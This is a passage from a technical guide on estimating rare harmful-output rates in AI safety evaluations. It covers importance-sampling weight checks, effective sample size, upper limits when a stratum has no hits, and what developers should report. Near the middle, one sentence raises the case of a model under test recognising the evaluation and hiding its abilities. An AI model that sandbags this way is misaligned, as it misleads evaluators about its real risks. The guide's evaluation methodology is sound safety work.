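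Whether this matters depends on how much harm the run has missed. Bai and Huang (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that a typical run can still give a good estimate when it leaves out a minor source of rare events. The running example supports them. The run with 38 hits gives a 95% interval of 0.00035 to 0.00067, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate nearly 95% of the time.

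If ordinary prompts had a risk of 0.0005 instead of 0.00001, 69% of runs would still have no hits among those prompts. Those runs would look just like the ones above, but their intervals would almost never contain the true rate of 0.000985.

### Checking the weights

The team can first check the mean weight, which should be close to 1 because the target probabilities add up to 1. When each draw picks its stratum at random, the mean of 3,000 weights usually falls between 0.94 and 1.06. If the team accidentally divides the proposal probability by the target probability, the mean is about 19.

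The team has to calculate the mean weight before normalising the weights, because normalising forces the mean to 1. Even then, the mean can be close to 1 when the estimate is badly wrong. If the team forgets the hacking stratum and splits the budget among the other three, the mean weight is about 0.99, but the estimated rate of cyber help falls by 98%. Outdated traffic shares also pass this check because they still add up to 1.

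The next check is the largest weight as a share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging this share over repeated samples and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. For prompt weights, the team can redraw prompts thousands of times without querying the model under test. With equal strata, the largest share is 0.13%.

Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, give an example that fails this check. The task was to estimate the chance that a ten-step software project takes more than 70 days. Under a seemingly sensible proposal that made every step four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 draws had 43% of the total weight.

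A small share for the largest weight can also be misleading. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, one item among a huge number has half of the target probability, but the proposal draws all items equally often. A sample that misses this item has equal weights and looks perfect. The problem shows up in the mean weight, which is about 0.5 instead of 1. If the missing item had only 0.1% of the target probability, the mean would be about 0.999, which is too close to 1 to reveal the problem.

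When an attack model writes the prompts or a modified model writes the responses, the weights can take many values, and the team can examine their upper tail. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a reliability check that needs only the weights. The check fits a standard heavy-tailed curve to the largest weights, and the fitted shape parameter k shows how quickly extreme weights become rarer. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) gives 0.7 as the highest k at which estimates are useful in practice. It also notes that weights with a finite variance, or even a fixed maximum, can behave at realistic sample sizes as if their variance were infinite. Pareto smoothing can also replace the largest weights with smoothed values, which makes the estimate more stable but generally biased.

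### Effective sample size, overall and for each harm

Effective sample size combines all the weights into one number:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal strata, this is 797 for 3,000 responses. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), which estimates the probability of large financial losses, records both this number and the largest share to check routinely whether a few draws dominate the result.

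The effective sample size formula ignores which trials ended in harm. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives direct sampling as an example. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws, even though the relative error grows without limit as the event gets rarer. The formula also can't give a value above the number of draws, so it can't show that a good proposal is more accurate than direct sampling. In Owen's project example, a better proposal lengthened only the four steps that determine the finishing date. Its effective sample size was 7,470 out of 200,000, but its variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

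Elvira and colleagues suggest a version for each quantity of interest, which replaces every weight w with w × h. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) uses the same formula and credits it to Owen. For a yes-or-no harm, only the weights of harmful trials count. This table gives both versions for cyber help, with 3,000 responses in each run:

| Quantity | Equal strata, typical run | Equal strata, one ordinary hit | Direct sampling, two hits |
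|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 38 | 38 | 2 |
| Estimated rate | 0.00051 | 0.00179 | 0.00067 |
| Effective sample size, overall | 797 | 797 | 3,000 |
| Effective sample size, cyber help | 38 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Relative standard error from the sample | 16% | 73% | 71% |
| True relative standard error | 27% | 27% | 81% |

The overall figure makes direct sampling look almost four times as good as equal strata, although direct sampling's true error is three times as large. The figure for cyber help is more useful, since it drops to 1.9 when a single ordinary hit dominates the estimate. But the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of this figure, so the two give almost the same information, and both look too good in a typical run.

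Elvira and colleagues also warn about resampling, in which a team redraws items in proportion to their weights to produce an unweighted dataset. The overall effective sample size calculated from that dataset is always at its maximum, even if the dataset consists of many copies of one item, so teams should calculate it from the original draws.

Counting hits in each stratum is the simplest way to find problems that don't appear in the weights. In the typical run, 38 of 750 hacking prompts and 0 of 750 ordinary prompts produce hits. Ordinary prompts make up nearly all of the target distribution, but with no hits among them, the estimate provides little information about their risk. The count doesn't establish whether that risk is low or the team was lucky, or whether the sample is missing some unusual kind of ordinary prompt.

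### Checking against known answers

The team can also check its weights by estimating a quantity it already knows. If 20% of logged prompts are not in English, their weighted share of the sample should be close to 20%. With equal strata and a similar mix of languages in each stratum, this estimate should fall between about 17% and 23% in 95% of runs. A larger difference suggests wrong weights or a sampling fault, such as a filter that drops some languages.

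The feature must not be one of the control variates in the regression, or the check would always pass. The check also doesn't cover features that nobody measured. For example, each language could have the right share of prompts while the most dangerous requests in each are missing.

Planting a harm tests more of the process. The team copies its sample and uses a rule fixed beforehand to replace the responses to a random 10% of ordinary prompts with prewritten harmful ones. It then runs the judging, audit and weighting as usual. The estimate should average 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097, with a standard error of about 0.011 if the judging is perfect. This can expose a wrong weight or a lost label, but it doesn't show that the test can find rare harms, because a planted harm with a risk of 0.00001 would produce no hit in most runs. Prewritten outputs may also be easier to judge than the model's own.

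If the planted rate comes out 20% too low, the team should find the cause instead of raising its real estimates by 25%, because those may not have the same error. Parulekar and Liu criticise a similar practice in research on rare outputs, where evaluators used the true probabilities to adjust estimates before scoring them. Those probabilities would not be available in deployment. The adjustment also prevented infinite scores for estimates of zero, which Parulekar and Liu avoid by using a score that stays finite at zero and can still penalise such estimates.

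A reference rate measured by direct sampling has its own error, as Angell and colleagues note about the 10,000 responses per request they used as a reference. Ten harmful responses out of 10,000 give a 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18% (their paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%), so a weighted estimate of 0.15% would be compatible with a reference of 0.10%.

Kaur recommends testing an attack method on a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harm, to check that the method can elicit it at all. Evaluators also need to know how often the method succeeds against acceptably safe models. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is good evidence of safety. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A positive control makes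 a failed attack look like stronger evidence of safety than it is if the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides its abilities.

The last check is to repeat the sampling with another random seed. Identical results suggest that saved responses were reused or the seed never changed, and very different results show that the reported error is too small. But two runs with similar results may both miss the same kind of hit. In the running example, there is a 98.5% chance that two runs contain no ordinary hit for cyber help. It would take about 92 runs, or 277,000 responses, for an even chance of seeing one.

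### Upper limits when a stratum has no hits

Since none of these checks can rule out unseen harm, the team should report an upper limit with the estimate. If n independent trials produce no hits, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the risk is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 750 ordinary prompts produced no hits, so the upper limit on their hit rate is 0.0040, the rate at which 750 prompts would have a 5% chance of producing none. The stratum's share is 0.97, so it adds 0.0039 to the limit on the overall rate, nearly eight times the overall estimate. Reducing this contribution to 0.0005 would take about 5,800 ordinary prompts without a hit.

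Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. With 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur points out that in the 1% comparison a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. One harmful output in 520 also favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. In the running example, finding no hits among 750 ordinary prompts shifts the odds towards a risk of 0.00001 over one of 0.0005 by a factor of only 1.4.

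The formula requires independent trials. If the 750 prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 30 templates, results from the same template would probably be similar. If the correlation between those results were 0.1, a common correction would reduce the effective number of trials to about 220. The formula would then give a limit of 1.4%, but Kaur advises against using it this way and recommends modelling the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives 0.8%, twice the limit for independent prompts.

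*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how to base a decision on a zero count. To pass, the procedure needed an upper limit on its false-detection rate below 20%, a tolerance set in advance. It made no false detections among 20 components, which gave a limit of 13.9%, so it passed. Splitting the components by operating regime gave 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but this lower figure was descriptive and was not used for the decision.

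Limits are much higher if reviewers read only part of the sample. In the audit design described earlier, they read about 74 unflagged outputs from ordinary prompts. If they find no harm from ordinary prompts, and the team assumes nothing about how much harm the judge misses, the limit on the ordinary stratum's contribution is about 0.038 instead of 0.0039.

### Intervals for weighted hits

The team also needs an upper limit for the overall rate, including the 38 hits from hacking prompts. Adding and subtracting two standard errors from the estimate doesn't account for hits from ordinary prompts that the sample missed. The bootstrap has the same problem because it resamples the observed results and can only repeat hits already among them.

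One safe approach is to calculate a limit for each stratum and add the limits up, weighted by target share. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, each of the four limits needs 98.75% confidence. For the typical run, the combined limit is 0.0065, about 13 times the estimate.

Epidemiologists use a less cautious method, the gamma interval, for age-standardised death rates, in which a death in one age group can count far more than a death in another. The upper limit is calculated as if one more death had occurred in the group with the largest weight. For the typical run, this gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 0.0043. The method requires the largest weight that any draw could have had, not just the largest in the sample, which is another reason to keep weights bounded.

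All these limits assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance; a team that can stop early needs a confidence sequence.

### Several rates from one sample

Harm rates estimated from a shared sample can be correlated. The correlation is practically zero when no response shows two harms, as in the calculations so far. But if every harmful response to an ordinary prompt showed all three harms, each pair of estimates would have a correlation of 0.65. Typical runs would not reveal this correlation, because they contain no harmful responses to ordinary prompts.

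The correlation matters when the team combines rates. The sum of the three estimates has a relative standard error of 16% if they are treated as independent, but 24% if their correlation is 0.65. The team can avoid estimating correlations by calculating the combined quantity for each response. For the difference between two rates, it averages w × (h₁ − h₂) and calculates the standard error of that average. For the probability of at least one harm, it sets h to 1 whenever any of the three occurs. That probability is lower than the sum of the rates if some responses show more than one harm.

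Three separate 95% intervals can all contain their true rates as little as 85% of the time. The team can raise this to at least 95% by using a 98.3% interval for each rate, which makes the intervals 22% wider under a normal approximation. Accounting for correlations between the estimates narrows them very little. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier on the standard error only falls from 2.39 to 2.35.

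Zero counts sometimes need no adjustment. If none of the 750 ordinary prompts led to any of the three harms, the limit of 0.0040 applies to the probability of at least one harm, so it also holds for all three individual probabilities at once.

A release rule may not need joint intervals either. Suppose the developer releases the model only if all three upper limits are below their thresholds. If one harm's true rate is above its threshold, a wrong release can happen only if the upper limit for that harm is below the true rate. With separate 95% limits, this happens at most 5% of the time. Joint limits are necessary if the developer publishes all three and wants 95% confidence that every one is correct.

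### What readers need to check the result

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None reported how strongly related the trials were. A weighted estimate needs more detail than a simple fraction:

| Item | What the team should report |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | Source and dates of the prompts, exclusions, stratum shares, and what counts as one trial |
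| Proposals | How the team chose prompts and responses in each round, including filters and model settings |
| Logged probabilities | Target and proposal probabilities for every draw, recorded at the time |
| Stopping rule | Planned sample size, reason for stopping, and any rounds or results left out |
| Judge | Criterion for each harm, judge version, instructions, and flagging threshold |
| Audit | Selection probability of every output, human labels, and how reviewers settled disagreements |
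| Rates and limits | Hits and trials by stratum, estimate, standard error, upper limit, and whether the confidence is separate or joint |

The developer should publish the target rates and decision rule before the test, as Kaur recommends, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. It should also report the outcome of each check, including any that failed.

Much of this fits in a file with one row per trial, where each row gives the stratum, probabilities, verdicts, audit probability and labels. Readers could then recalculate every rate without seeing a harmful prompt or response. They would still have to trust the labels and the developer's account of its traffic, unless an independent evaluator can inspect the originals.

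For cyber help in the typical run, with people labelling every output, the main result could read: "We estimate 51 harmful replies per 100,000, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 430 per 100,000 (gamma method). We found 38 harmful replies to 750 hacking prompts and none to 750 ordinary prompts, which represent 97% of expected use."
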